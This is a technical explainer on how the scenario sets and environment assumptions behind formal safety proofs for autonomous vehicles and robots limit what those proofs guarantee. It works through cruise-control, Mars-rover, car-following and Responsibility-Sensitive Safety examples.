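# Choosing scenario sets for safety proofs: how coverage of behaviour limits runtime guarantees

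## What a safety proof covers and where it stops

A safety proof for an autonomous system is a mathematical argument that no harm occurs in any behaviour of a model of that system. Researchers have produced such proofs for ground robots that avoid obstacles, for railway systems and for ACAS X, an airborne collision-avoidance system. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists all three as applications of one theorem prover. The model contains the system's decision rules and a description of its surroundings, such as how hard a car can brake on a wet road or what the driver ahead may do. The proof applies to a real vehicle only as far as the model includes what happens on the road, so a designer who wants a useful guarantee has to decide which behaviours to include.

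### Behaviours, scenarios and actors

A *behaviour* is a sequence over time of the states and actions of the system and everything around it. For example, a car approaches a crossing at a given speed, and two seconds later a pedestrian steps off the kerb. A *scenario* describes a situation and how it may unfold, and it can stand for one behaviour or many. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) gives the examples of a car that drives at 15 m/s, which researchers on automated driving call a concrete scenario, and a car that drives at some speed between 10 and 20 m/s, which they call a logical scenario. A functional scenario is even less specific and describes the situation in ordinary language, such as a car on a straight road at high speed.

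Terminology still varies. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) uses "scenario class" for any set of concrete scenarios that results from abstracting from a fixed set of characteristics, including logical scenarios, whereas de Gelder and colleagues count a logical scenario as a plain scenario. The difference matters little for a proof, which depends on the *scenario set*, meaning all the behaviours that its model allows. The set can't be written out as a list, since a speed range alone contains infinitely many values. It is defined indirectly by the model's equations, parameter ranges and rules, so it is easy to lose track of what it contains.

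*Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) adopts a definition of an actor as an element of a scene "acting on its own behalf". An automated car is a *controlled actor* because its designer sets its decision rule. Other drivers and pedestrians are *uncontrolled actors* because the designer can only assume limits on what they do. The *environment model* is the part of the model that covers uncontrolled actors and the physical surroundings.

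Platzer models an uncontrolled actor with nondeterministic choice. For example, the car in front may brake or accelerate at each step. The model includes both possibilities without assigning probabilities, and the proof must hold for both. He justifies this by our limited knowledge of what other agents will do. He also recommends nondeterministic choice for the controlled car, even when the designer knows exactly how the controller weighs distance, gear and passenger comfort. His reason is that a model that just says "accelerate or brake" is easier to reason about and includes the exact controller as one case.

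The last term is *safety property*. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop on verification and robotics, gives the standard definition, that something bad never happens. It contrasts this with liveness, which means that something good eventually happens. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies the safety property "no collision with a pedestrian" but fails the liveness property "the passenger arrives".

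### The inclusion argument

Write $M$ for the scenario set. The logic of a safety proof then takes two lines:

$$\text{Proof:}\quad \text{every behaviour } b \in M \text{ is safe.}$$

$$\text{Operation:}\quad \text{if the observed behaviour } b^{*} \in M, \text{ then } b^{*} \text{ is safe.}$$

If $b^{*}$ lies outside $M$, the proof gives no reason to expect either a collision or a harmless outcome.

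Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the same step in a form that shows where the burden falls. They call a property of the model an abstract guarantee, $\hat G$, and a property of the deployed system an operational guarantee, $G$. An assumption $A$ links the two:

$$(m, x \models \hat G) \wedge (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G)$$

Here $m$ is the model, $x$ the data and other material that went into the design, $w$ the real system, $e$ the conditions it meets in operation, and $u$ all four together. A theorem prover can establish the first conjunct, but the second is a claim about the world, which no computation on the model can settle. Li and colleagues therefore require that an assumption be falsifiable. "The environment behaves reasonably" doesn't qualify, because no observation could violate it.

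In one of Platzer's teaching examples, a ball starts at height $H$ and falls under gravity $g$. When it hits the ground, its velocity is reversed and multiplied by a damping coefficient $c$ between 0 and 1. The claim that the ball always stays between the ground and $H$ is false as stated, because the ball could be thrown upwards at the start. Platzer adds the assumptions that the ball starts at rest, that $g > 0$ and that $c = 1$. With these assumptions, the claim is true for every run of the model.

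But $c = 1$ describes a ball that loses no speed when it bounces. Platzer chooses this value to keep the notation short and mentions that slightly more general versions also hold. Read literally, the repaired claim leaves a rubber ball with $c = 0.8$ outside $M$, even though that ball never rises above $H$ when dropped from rest. A ball thrown upwards does rise above $H$, but it is also outside $M$, and the proof does not distinguish the two cases.

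For a vehicle the claim has the same shape. In his lecture slides Platzer, in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, writes it as

$$A \rightarrow [(\mathit{ctrl}; \mathit{plant})^{*}]\,S$$

A safety proof shows that if the initial assumptions $A$ hold, the safety condition $S$ holds after any number of rounds of control decisions (*ctrl*) and physical motion (*plant*). But $S$ may not express the safety property that matters, and $A$ may be so strict that the system could never be switched on. The controller in the model may also differ from the code in the car, and the modelled physics may differ from real physics. Some difference between the model and the real system is inevitable. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) attributes it to oversights by experts who build models by hand and to statistical noise in models learned from data.

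Testing has nearly the opposite weakness, because a test covers only the one behaviour it runs. If the car stops in time at 15 m/s, that result strictly covers only 15 m/s under the conditions of that run. An engineer who concludes that the car would also stop at 15.5 m/s is assuming that its performance varies smoothly enough. A proof over the range from 10 to 20 m/s covers every speed in that range, but a test drive with a real car involves the real brakes and the real road, including whatever the modeller forgot. *IDDMBSE* (2026), which proposes combining proofs, tests and runtime monitoring, states that testing cannot guarantee the absence of faults and that formal model checking needs abstractions that quickly lose fidelity.

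### A cruise control and its driver

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, worked through a case in which one can watch a guarantee get narrower. The controlled actor is a cruise-control program. The uncontrolled actor is the human driver of the same car, who can still use the pedals. The program has no direct access to the road; other software turns sensor readings into four yes-or-no percepts:

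- it is safe to accelerate
- the car is at the speed limit
- the driver is braking
- the driver is accelerating

The program stores percepts as "beliefs" and picks an action by rule. The original version accelerates only when the "safe" percept is present, even if the driver is pressing the accelerator, and brakes when that percept disappears.

The researchers wanted to show that, once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking, so it never remains forever in a situation it believes is unsafe without braking. This is weaker than showing that the car does not crash, because the formula has the "eventually" form of a liveness property and sets no limit on the delay before braking. The formula also concerns only the program's beliefs, so the car could satisfy it even if a sensor wrongly reported safe conditions.

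They checked the property with a model checker, a tool that explores every state the program can reach in a given environment model. Their first environment model was *unstructured*, meaning that any of the sixteen combinations of the four percepts could follow any action. The check succeeded after exploring 4,906 states in 32 minutes 17 seconds. Their second model was *structured*, meaning that it included assumptions about how the environment behaves. They assumed that the driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time, and accelerates only when it is safe. As worded, the two assumptions rule out six of the sixteen combinations. With this model, the check explored 1,677 states in 8 minutes 22 seconds.

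The absolute numbers of states depend on the set-up. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018), an earlier abstract of the same work, reports a drop from 949 states to 355. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), the later journal version, keeps the assumption about safe acceleration but replaces the other one, and reports a drop from 7,378 states to 2,947. In each case the assumptions leave between 34 and 40 per cent of the states.

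So far, limiting the proof to a set of scenarios has only saved time. The original controller satisfies the property whatever the driver does, and the wider proof would take only 24 minutes longer.

For the second controller, the researchers removed the restrictions that let the original program override the driver, because many people think an automated vehicle should not be able to do that. The property no longer holds in the unstructured model, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from ever braking. The check still succeeds in the structured model, but only because that model assumes no driver behaves this way, a safeguard the program itself used to provide.

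The researchers then ran the modified program in a motorway simulator and found that they could make the car crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions. The proof was correct, but this behaviour was outside $M$. The researchers had also generated a monitor from the same description of the environment as the structured model. It logged an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, indicating that the system was in an unverified state.

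An error of this kind does not always mean danger. A driver who presses both pedals at once also breaks an assumption, but Ferrando and colleagues point out that this might not cause a crash. They leave open how to tell dangerous violations from harmless ones. Their study also has no data on how often real drivers break either assumption, so it is hard to judge how useful the narrower guarantee is on a road.

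### The price of an assumption

Designers cannot always stay with unstructured models, as a second case in the journal version shows. Ferrando and colleagues simulated the Mars rover Curiosity patrolling four waypoints while raising and lowering its camera mast and moving its arm. The environment can supply eight different beliefs, so without constraints 256 combinations are possible after every action, and the model checker crashed when it ran out of memory. With nine constraints on the environment, it finished in 51 seconds after 10,438 states, but the resulting proof depends on those constraints.

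The nine constraints are not equally risky. One excludes the case in which the rover believes its mast is both open and closed, which cannot happen if the sensors work. Another assumes that a command to open the mast always results in an open mast. This excludes every behaviour in which the motor jams, although motors do jam in practice. When the researchers forced this failure in the simulation, the monitor reported a violation as soon as the rover issued its next command, to turn its wheels, without confirmation that the mast had opened.

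Adding an assumption removes behaviours from $M$. By the inclusion argument, if every behaviour in the larger set was safe, every behaviour in the smaller set is too. An extra assumption therefore never invalidates a safety proof, and it often makes one possible. It also narrows the range of real events the proof covers, unless the removed behaviours could not have occurred anyway. The proof itself does not show when a designer has assumed too much, and in the extreme case it succeeds only because its assumptions exclude every unsafe behaviour.

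A narrow guarantee can still be sensible. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* observes that most deployed autonomous systems work in bounded environments or with restricted human interaction, and regards many of these limits as deliberate choices that make deployment feasible and safe. For example, a factory that fences off its robot makes it almost certain that no person is within reach. Stated conditions of this kind, such as place, weather and speed, make up the system's *operating domain*. The cruise-control designers cannot restrict the driver's use of the pedals in this way.

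Assumptions about people are also the ones researchers seldom write down. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. More than half of the labels they gave these assumptions concern the model itself, and less than 6 per cent concern human behaviour. Their survey left out research on human interaction with such systems, which must lower the figure for human behaviour somewhat. Even so, many of these systems share a road or a workspace with people, and a proof about them depends on some assumption about what those people will do, whether or not anyone has stated it.

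## Listing the proof's assumptions and sorting the actors

A designer can list a model's assumptions, including the unstated ones, by going through it symbol by symbol. Some assumptions are explicit and appear before the arrow in Platzer's formula. Others are implicit in a parameter range, the timing of the control loop or the map on which the modelled cars drive. For each assumption, the designer records the quantity, its bound, the source of the bound and what someone would observe if the assumption failed. An engineer who had no part in the proof can then check the assumption against the car and the road.

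### One car following another

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses following distance as an example of a safety requirement. An automated car must keep enough distance to react if the car in front suddenly brakes. The distance needed depends on how hard each car can brake and on road friction. SACE requires developers to validate their assumptions about braking and friction and document them in the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe.

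The calculation is short. Suppose both cars are travelling at speed $v$ on a straight, level road when the lead driver brakes. The lead car slows at no more than $b_{\text{lead}}$. The automated car continues at $v$ for a reaction time $\rho$ and then slows at $b_{\text{own}}$ or more, where $b_{\text{own}}$ is the smaller of the two braking limits. It stops behind the lead car if the initial gap $d$ satisfies

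$$d > v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2\,b_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v^2}{2\,b_{\text{lead}}}$$

With $v = 20$ m/s, $\rho = 0.5$ s, $b_{\text{own}} = 5$ m/s² and $b_{\text{lead}} = 8$ m/s², the gap must exceed $10 + 40 - 25 = 25$ metres. These values are illustrative, although *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) also uses 8 m/s² as the limit for other vehicles in its test scenarios.

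| Quantity | Bound | Source of the bound | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial gap | more than 25 m | calculation from the other rows | gap sensor reads 26 m or less |
| Reaction time of the automated car | at most 0.5 s | timing tests of software and brakes | logs show a longer delay before braking |
| Braking of the automated car | at least 5 m/s² | brake tests at full load on a wet road | full braking gives less than 5 m/s² |
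| Braking of the lead car | at most 8 m/s² | brake tests of production cars | radar shows the lead car slowing faster |
| Error of the gap sensor | at most 1 m | manufacturer's specification | two such sensors differ by more than 2 m |
| Road friction coefficient | at least 0.6 | stated operating domain | wheels slip under moderate braking |

The table also needs to include the assumption that both cars travel at the same speed, at most 20 m/s, because the formula uses the same $v$ for both. If the lead car is travelling at only 15 m/s, the required gap grows from 25 to about 36 metres. The proof also assumes that the road is straight and level, and that the automated car doesn't speed up during the half second before it brakes.

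The braking and friction rows depend on each other. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, tyres can slow a car by at most about 5.9 m/s², so the follower's assumed 5 m/s² leaves a small margin, and ice would violate both assumptions. The lead car needs a drier road to reach 8 m/s². The proof allows both braking values together, so it covers a lead car that brakes on a dry patch while the follower is still on a wet one. On a uniformly wet road, it requires a longer gap than necessary.

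A manufacturer's bound on sensor error usually holds only under certain conditions. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) works through a simplified emergency-braking system with three distance sensors. The radar has a guaranteed error bound only if the car in front has at least a certain width, and the laser only if the air is free of rain, snow and the like. The third sensor, a camera with a machine-learning model, has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. If the radar and the laser are both within 1 metre of the true distance, the median is too, however wrong the camera is, because the median of three numbers never falls outside the range between any two of them. This proves the bound for wide vehicles in clear air. The proof may not cover a motorcycle or a snowstorm, and Vin and colleagues test the remaining conditions in simulation. The sensor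 row in the table therefore needs to include the vehicle's width and the weather as well.

Friction is harder to observe. A car can detect a slippery road from wheel slip only once it brakes, which may be too late. Hawkins and colleagues allow a proxy where sensors can't measure a condition directly. In their example, a car's operating domain has a maximum rainfall, and the car assumes it has reached that limit when its automatic wipers switch to rapid. They accept this because the wipers switch at a lower rainfall intensity than the maximum. The same sensor would not detect ice on a clear night, so a designer who uses it as a proxy for friction also needs an assumption about temperature.

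### From the operating domain to operating scenarios

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York issued version 1.1 of SACE in July 2026. SACE is guidance and has no legal force of its own. In its first stage, developers define what the system does autonomously, then its operating domain (the "operational domain model"), and then the operating scenarios within that domain. They must validate the domain model's scope and level of detail and document the results.

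A domain model with too little detail can miss a hazard. A model for an office robot might list "doors" and "walls", but a laser scanner may miss a translucent door, so Hawkins and colleagues say the model should include the material. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they want "children" and "adults" listed separately. But with too much detail, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to analyse.

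In *Defining operating scenarios*, Hawkins says developers can draw scenarios from expert knowledge, existing scenario collections, collision databases and recordings from vehicle fleets. He warns against relying on lists of driving skills, such as the US road-safety agency's "Perform car following (including stop and go)", because they lack the detailed situations that a hazard analysis needs.

A designer can turn skills into situations by combining them with conditions from the operating domain. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026), from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, does this for 21 driving tasks and six layers of conditions, such as road geometry, moving objects and weather. The authors call their list of tasks illustrative. Their worked example is a lane change on a three-lane highway, at night and in rain, with a friction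 coefficient of 0.6. Another car cuts into the target lane, leaving 1.5 seconds before a collision at current speeds. These single values suit a test, but for a proof the designer would replace them with ranges, such as every friction coefficient from 0.6 upwards.

Hawkins and colleagues then have developers break each scenario into steps and mark where the system needs information and where it must decide. At every decision, developers compare what is true, what the system believes and what it could do. For example, a robot might believe its path is clear when an object lies in it, continue at its current speed and collide with the object. In car following, the equivalent case is a lead car that is braking when the automated car hasn't detected it. Working through that case exposes the proof's assumptions about sensor error and reaction time.

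SACE asks developers to identify the relevant scenarios as completely and correctly as possible, but accepts that nobody can specify them exhaustively for an open environment such as an urban street. It asks for a range of experienced people to review the scenarios and suggests comparing them with field data. Developers who use a formal proof must also justify every assumption and abstraction in the model, whether about the system or its surroundings. Hawkins and colleagues advise caution with such proofs and want testing alongside them. This is sensible advice for a scenario set, since a reviewer can miss the same behaviour the modeller missed.

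### Why a list of concrete situations is not enough

The three levels of scenario description correspond to stages of this work. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) proposes starting with functional scenarios, in words, so that experts can discuss them during hazard analysis. Developers then refine these into logical and finally concrete ones. For car following, the levels might look like this:

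- **Functional:** an automated car follows another car on a main road, and the lead driver brakes hard.
- **Logical:** both cars travel at 10 to 20 m/s, the gap is 26 to 100 m, the lead car slows at 4 to 8 m/s², and the friction coefficient is 0.6 to 1.
- **Concrete:** both cars travel at 20 m/s, the gap is 40 m, the lead car slows at 6 m/s², and the friction coefficient is 0.8.

*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios at the trajectory level from those at the attribute level. The difference matters for a proof because a driver can brake in many ways from the same initial speed and gap. A concrete scenario can also specify a person's habits. In the adaptive cruise control example of *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches*, the driver has a high need for safety and chooses a large following distance, but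 a proof for that product has to cover the driver who chooses the shortest setting.

It may seem that a computer could simply check every concrete situation. Pek and colleagues counted how many there would be for a car among 10 other road users on 5 lanes. Each road user has 4 variables (two for position, then velocity and orientation), and each lane has 3 (width, curvature and rate of curvature). The automated car has 8, including its mass and the road friction. With 20 possible values per variable, the number of distinct situations is

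$$(20^4)^{10} \cdot (20^3)^5 \cdot 20^8 = 20^{63} \approx 10^{82}$$

This is more than the number of atoms in the universe. A computer that checked a billion situations per second would need about $10^{73}$ seconds to check them all. The count is also too low, because it doesn't distinguish lorries from cyclists and each situation is a snapshot that doesn't include what everyone does next.

Even a list short enough to check leaves out possible values. The six quantities in the car-following table give 64 million combinations at 20 values each, which a computer could check, but the result would not apply to the values it skipped. An inequality such as $d > 25$ m covers every distance above 25 m.

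### Sampling scenarios or computing all their outcomes

Two software tools that describe traffic scenes in similar-looking code differ on this point. One of them, Scenic, is a probabilistic programming language for generating test scenarios. Its tutorial *Dynamic Scenarios* includes a car that brakes when a pedestrian comes within a threshold distance. Scenic draws the threshold at random between 4 and 7 once per simulation, and draws a new braking strength, on average 0.8 of the maximum, at every time step in which the car brakes. Each simulation therefore tests one behaviour, as a test drive does.

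A Scenic program can also contain requirements, such as that no pedestrian comes close to a parked car before the automated car does. When a simulation violates a requirement, Scenic rejects it and samples another. This is convenient for testing, but each requirement excludes behaviours just as an assumption in a proof does, so anyone who bases a safety claim on the results should list the requirements among its assumptions.

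Verse, a Python library from the University of Illinois, computes sets of outcomes. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) demonstrate it with two drones on three vertically stacked tracks. A drone that gets too close to another on its own track moves to the track above or below, and from the middle track it may do either. For every possible choice, Verse computes a reachable set large enough to contain all the positions the drone could get to, and it checks these sets for collisions. Of the four branches it finds in this example, only the one in which the blue drone moves down to avoid the red one is unsafe. Random sampling would probably find that branch soon too, but it could never show that the other three are safe.

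The 2023 version treated the physics of each drone as a black box and estimated the reachable sets statistically from simulations, so its result was not a proof. Li, Zhu and colleagues note that Verse could use methods based on the equations of motion where these are available, and a designer who wants a proof needs such a method. Li, Braught and colleagues (2026), in *Verse*, have since proved that the mathematical model Verse builds from the code has exactly the same runs as the scenario. Their version also represents sensor error as a set of possible values. For example, suppose a car brakes when its sensor reads a gap of less than 26 metres. If the true gap is 26.5 metres and the error is at most 1 metre, the model includes both the run in which the car brakes and the run in which it doesn't. Verse checked a scenario with 7 agents and 37 modes (discrete states such as "cruise" or "change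 lane") in 90 seconds on a laptop.

Verse is therefore the better basis for a proof, provided the method for computing reachable sets is sound. But it covers only the behaviour the code allows. In the two-lane highway example, the map lets a car cruise or change between the lanes. A switch to a lane that doesn't exist has no effect, so the model doesn't include a driver turning onto the hard shoulder. The map imposes this restriction, so a reader who checks only the cars' decision rules would miss it.

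Vin and colleagues object that Verse has limited ability to represent complex environments and machine-learning components. Their tool, ScenicProver, extends Scenic with contracts that pair an assumption about a component's inputs with a guarantee about its behaviour. Users can support a contract with a machine-checked proof, a manufacturer's specification or simulation tests, and the tool records which evidence supports which guarantee. If some of the evidence is from tests, the guarantee for the whole system is probabilistic. These contracts make Scenic useful in a safety argument, but a probabilistic guarantee based on sampled scenarios is weaker than a proof that covers all of them.

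### Can the designer enforce the rule?

Code for a traffic scene contains decision rules for every car, including cars with human drivers. The designer sorts the actors by whether he can enforce their rules or can only assume them.

The automated car's planning software passes the test, since the designer writes it and can prevent changes. The test concerns only decisions, so the car's brakes and sensors still need bounds. Pek and colleagues choose the automated car's trajectory but allow for sensor noise, disturbances and errors in the vehicle model when they compute where it might end up. A second automated car from the same fleet is also a controlled actor if it runs the same protected software, but a car from another manufacturer is uncontrolled, even though a program drives it.

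People inside the car are easy to misclassify. In the cruise-control study by Ferrando and colleagues, the proof came to depend on the driver once the program could no longer override him. Handing control to a person has a similar effect. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that drivers need around 35 seconds to stabilise an automated car's steering after taking over, and a car at 20 m/s covers 700 metres in that time. A design that requires a faster takeover relies on an assumption about an uncontrolled actor.

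Traffic law doesn't make other drivers controlled actors, because the designer can't enforce it. Pek and colleagues begin by assuming that other vehicles obey certain rules, such as not reversing in a lane or entering one meant for oncoming traffic. They name each assumption, and if a vehicle breaks one, their software drops that assumption for that vehicle only.

A designer who is unsure whether an actor is controllable should treat it as uncontrolled. If the actor is controllable after all, the model contains some behaviours that would never occur, and the proof is harder than necessary. Treating an uncontrolled actor as controllable leaves out behaviours that can occur. ScenicProver defines the environment as everything other than the system's components, which has the same cautious effect.

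### Putting the assumptions into the claim

"The automated car keeps a safe distance" gives a reader no way to tell when the proof applies. A claim that includes the list is longer:

> Suppose an automated car is following a lead car on a straight, level road with a friction coefficient of at least 0.6, and both are travelling at the same speed of at most 20 m/s. The gap sensor reads more than 26 m with an error of at most 1 m, and the lead car slows at no more than 8 m/s². If the automated car starts to brake within 0.5 s, without first speeding up, and then slows at 5 m/s² or more, it stops without hitting the lead car.

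If another driver cuts in 15 metres ahead, the gap condition fails and the claim no longer applies. If the car hits the lead car, either one of the conditions was false or the proof contains a mistake, and investigators can use the last column of the table to see what to look for in the logs.

A probabilistic claim also needs a specified distribution of cases, because a percentage of cases has no meaning without one. In the emergency-braking example, Vin and colleagues imagine a regulator who requires the car to keep a minimum distance in a stated percentage of cases, with a stated confidence. If the car does so in 99 per cent of the drives that a Scenic program generates, that figure depends on the program's probabilities, which may differ from those of real traffic.

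Hawkins and colleagues include two claims in the safety case: the system is sufficiently safe within its defined operating context, and it remains sufficiently safe outside it. The car-following proof supports only the first claim, so developers need separate evidence for the second about what the car does once a condition fails.

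## Bounding what uncontrolled actors may do

In the car-following claim, the lead car slows at no more than 8 m/s². The designer can't enforce that limit, so he has to justify it, and the number may depend on the justification. He could base it on how hard a car can brake, how hard it is legally expected to brake, how hard an experienced driver would expect it to brake, or how hard cars have braked in recordings.

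A safety proof has to assume some limit on what other actors do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) shows why with the example of a car surrounded by other cars. The paper defines an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. The surrounded car has no such action, because the other cars could all close in at once. Any safety proof for that car therefore has to exclude something the other cars could physically do.

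### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a framework called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It expresses mathematically one interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A car that follows RSS should never cause an accident and should be cautious enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, but other road users could still hit it. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no accidents, a situation the researchers call "utopia".

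RSS starts from five informal principles. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way, should be careful where visibility is poor, and should avoid any crash they can avoid without causing another. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains how to turn these principles into a theorem. Each driving situation has a rule with two parts: a condition that the car can check from current positions and speeds, and a "proper response", a way of driving that keeps the car safe, usually until it stops. The theorem is that if the condition holds when the response begins, no collision follows. The proof may assume that other drivers respect the principles, but the designer must then show that the automated car respects them too, so that others can rely on it.

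For car following, the condition is a minimum gap. Suppose the automated car is travelling at $v_{\text{own}}$ and the lead car at $v_{\text{lead}}$ when the lead driver brakes. The derivation compares the places where the two cars stop:

1. During the response time $\rho$, the automated car may do anything its engine and brakes allow. In the worst case it accelerates at $a$, covers $v_{\text{own}}\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches the speed $v_{\text{own}} + a\rho$.
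2. It then brakes at $b_{\text{own}}$ or more, which takes at most another $(v_{\text{own}} + a\rho)^2 / 2b_{\text{own}}$.
3. The lead car brakes at $b_{\text{lead}}$ or less, so it travels at least $v_{\text{lead}}^2 / 2b_{\text{lead}}$ before it stops.

The gap $d$ has to make up the difference:

$$d > \max\left(0,\; v_{\text{own}}\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_{\text{own}} + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2\,b_{\text{lead}}}\right)$$

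Suppose an automated car follows another car, both at 20 m/s. The automated car takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more. If the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the gap must exceed $10 + 0.25 + 36.75 - 25 = 22.0$ metres. With the same automated car, the required gap grows to 27.0 metres if the lead car can brake at 10 m/s², because the last term falls to 20. If the lead car can stop instantly, the last term is zero and the required gap is 47.0 metres.

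The earlier car-following calculation gave 25 metres because it assumed that the follower brakes at only 5 m/s² and doesn't speed up first. Allowing for acceleration before braking raises this to about 29 metres. Hasuo cites example values with a shorter response time of 0.3 s but comfortable braking at 4 m/s², which give 34 metres at the same speed. Gentler braking therefore requires a longer gap, but the designer can choose how gently the follower brakes.

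Comparing stopping positions is enough only if the gap is smallest at the start or at the end. Hasuo ensures this by assuming $b_{\text{own}} < b_{\text{lead}}$. Then, once the braking follower is faster than the lead car, it stays faster until it stops, so the gap can't shrink and then grow again.

The assumption is easy to overlook because a follower with better brakes seems safer. If the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead car at 6 m/s², with everything else as before, the formula gives a minimum gap of 4.5 metres. But after 2.5 seconds, when both cars have slowed to 5 m/s, the follower has gained 5.0 metres on the lead car, so the cars would collide if they started with a gap of 4.7 metres, even though that gap satisfies the formula.

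### What the proofs of RSS establish

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the argument with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. In their model, two cars at a safe distance may each have any acceleration between maximum braking and maximum acceleration. When the distance is no longer safe, the follower must brake at $b_{\text{own}}$ or more, while the lead car may still do anything up to its own braking limit. The cars then move, and the cycle repeats any number of times, with new accelerations each time.

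The proof rests on a condition that every round preserves. With $x$ for position along the lane, it reads

$$x_{\text{own}} + \frac{v_{\text{own}}^2}{2\,b_{\text{own}}} \;\le\; x_{\text{lead}} + \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2\,b_{\text{lead}}}$$

The follower could always stop before the point where the lead car would stop under its hardest braking. The result covers every controller that stays within the limits. Strauss and Mitsch then proved that some specific controllers stay within them, and compiled those controllers to Python while preserving the proof.

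The braking limits are symbols, and the theorem holds for any positive values with $b_{\text{own}} < b_{\text{lead}}$, so it doesn't establish whether 8 m/s² is right for the cars on a given road. The model also measures distance along the lane, which leaves out the shape of the road, and in this situation neither car can roll backwards.

A second theorem covers two cars approaching each other in the same lane. The safe distance is the sum of the distances each car needs to respond and stop. With both cars at 20 m/s and the values above, that is 47 metres each, or 94 in total. This theorem relies on much stronger assumptions about the other driver. In car following, the proof assumes only an upper limit on how hard he brakes, and a driver who does nothing stays within it. Here he must start braking within half a second and slow at 6 m/s² or more, so a driver looking at his phone is outside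 the scenario set.

More complicated manoeuvres may need still narrower assumptions. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, proved properties of a car that has to merge between two others and stop at a set place on the hard shoulder. The automated car keeps an RSS distance from the car ahead, which allows for emergency braking, but the conditions for the whole manoeuvre include the assumption that the three other vehicles hold constant speed. The proof for the whole manoeuvre therefore doesn't cover a driver who eases off the accelerator to let the car in.

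Half of RSS also lacks a mathematical proof. Hasuo argues only informally that the automated car respects the five principles, because nobody has defined them formally. That argument may be good enough for a court or an insurer, but it is weaker than the collision theorem and shouldn't be given the same authority.

### Physical limits

The widest useful bound is what physics allows. On a level road, tyres can decelerate a car by at most the friction coefficient times gravity, which is 9.8 m/s² for a coefficient of 1. Even a drunk or malicious driver can't exceed this limit, and the designer doesn't need to know local laws or driving habits to use it.

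But a car that hits something can stop far more abruptly than its brakes allow. Hasuo's proof excludes a lead car that is hit by a comet, on the grounds that nobody would hold the follower responsible. The 8 m/s² bound on braking excludes that case, but it also excludes a lead car that runs into a broken-down lorry, which is much more common. A designer who wants to cover the lorry collision needs something close to the 47-metre gap.

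At 20 m/s, 47 metres is more than two seconds of driving. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends narrower bounds by arguing that excessive caution would worsen traffic flow and annoy other drivers. It points out that people following a car assume it will brake like an ordinary car, not a racing car. A long gap also affects safety because it encourages other drivers to move into it, and the automated car then has to open the gap again.

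Weather makes a single worst-case bound even less practical. If the follower might be on ice, where it can brake at only 1 m/s², while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry patch, the formula gives a gap of about 206 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) raises this objection using the example of an icy hill and a flat dry road, and questions whether people would want a vehicle that always allowed for the icy hill. It proposes dividing the operating domain into many small regions with strict limits and proving safety in each. This shortens the gap on dry roads, but the car then has to identify which region it is in, and friction is hard to observe before braking.

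Pedestrians are harder to bound because they can change speed and direction quickly. Slides by the engineering association IEEE (2022) list published speeds that range from a maximum of 1.8 m/s for walking to 12.4 m/s for running. At the walking speed, a pedestrian three metres from the lane reaches it in 1.7 seconds, during which a car at 13.8 m/s (about 50 km/h) travels 23 metres. At the running speed, the pedestrian reaches the lane in a quarter of a second, and the car travels only about 3 metres. A car that had to assume anyone on the pavement might sprint into its lane could hardly use a city street.

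### Legal behaviour

Assuming that drivers obey traffic law excludes many of these behaviours. On an ordinary two-lane road, any oncoming driver could physically swerve across the centre line at any moment, and if the proof has to allow for that, the automated car can't drive there at all. Most of the difficulty goes away if the proof may assume that nobody enters a lane meant for the opposite direction.

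Legal bounds also have the advantage that they are public, that someone other than the car's designers wrote them, and that other drivers are supposed to know them. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff add that if their car has kept to its verified plans and a collision still happens, the manufacturer can use the evidence to argue that another road user broke a rule. However, these bounds weaken the guarantee, which rules out collisions only if other road users obey the law.

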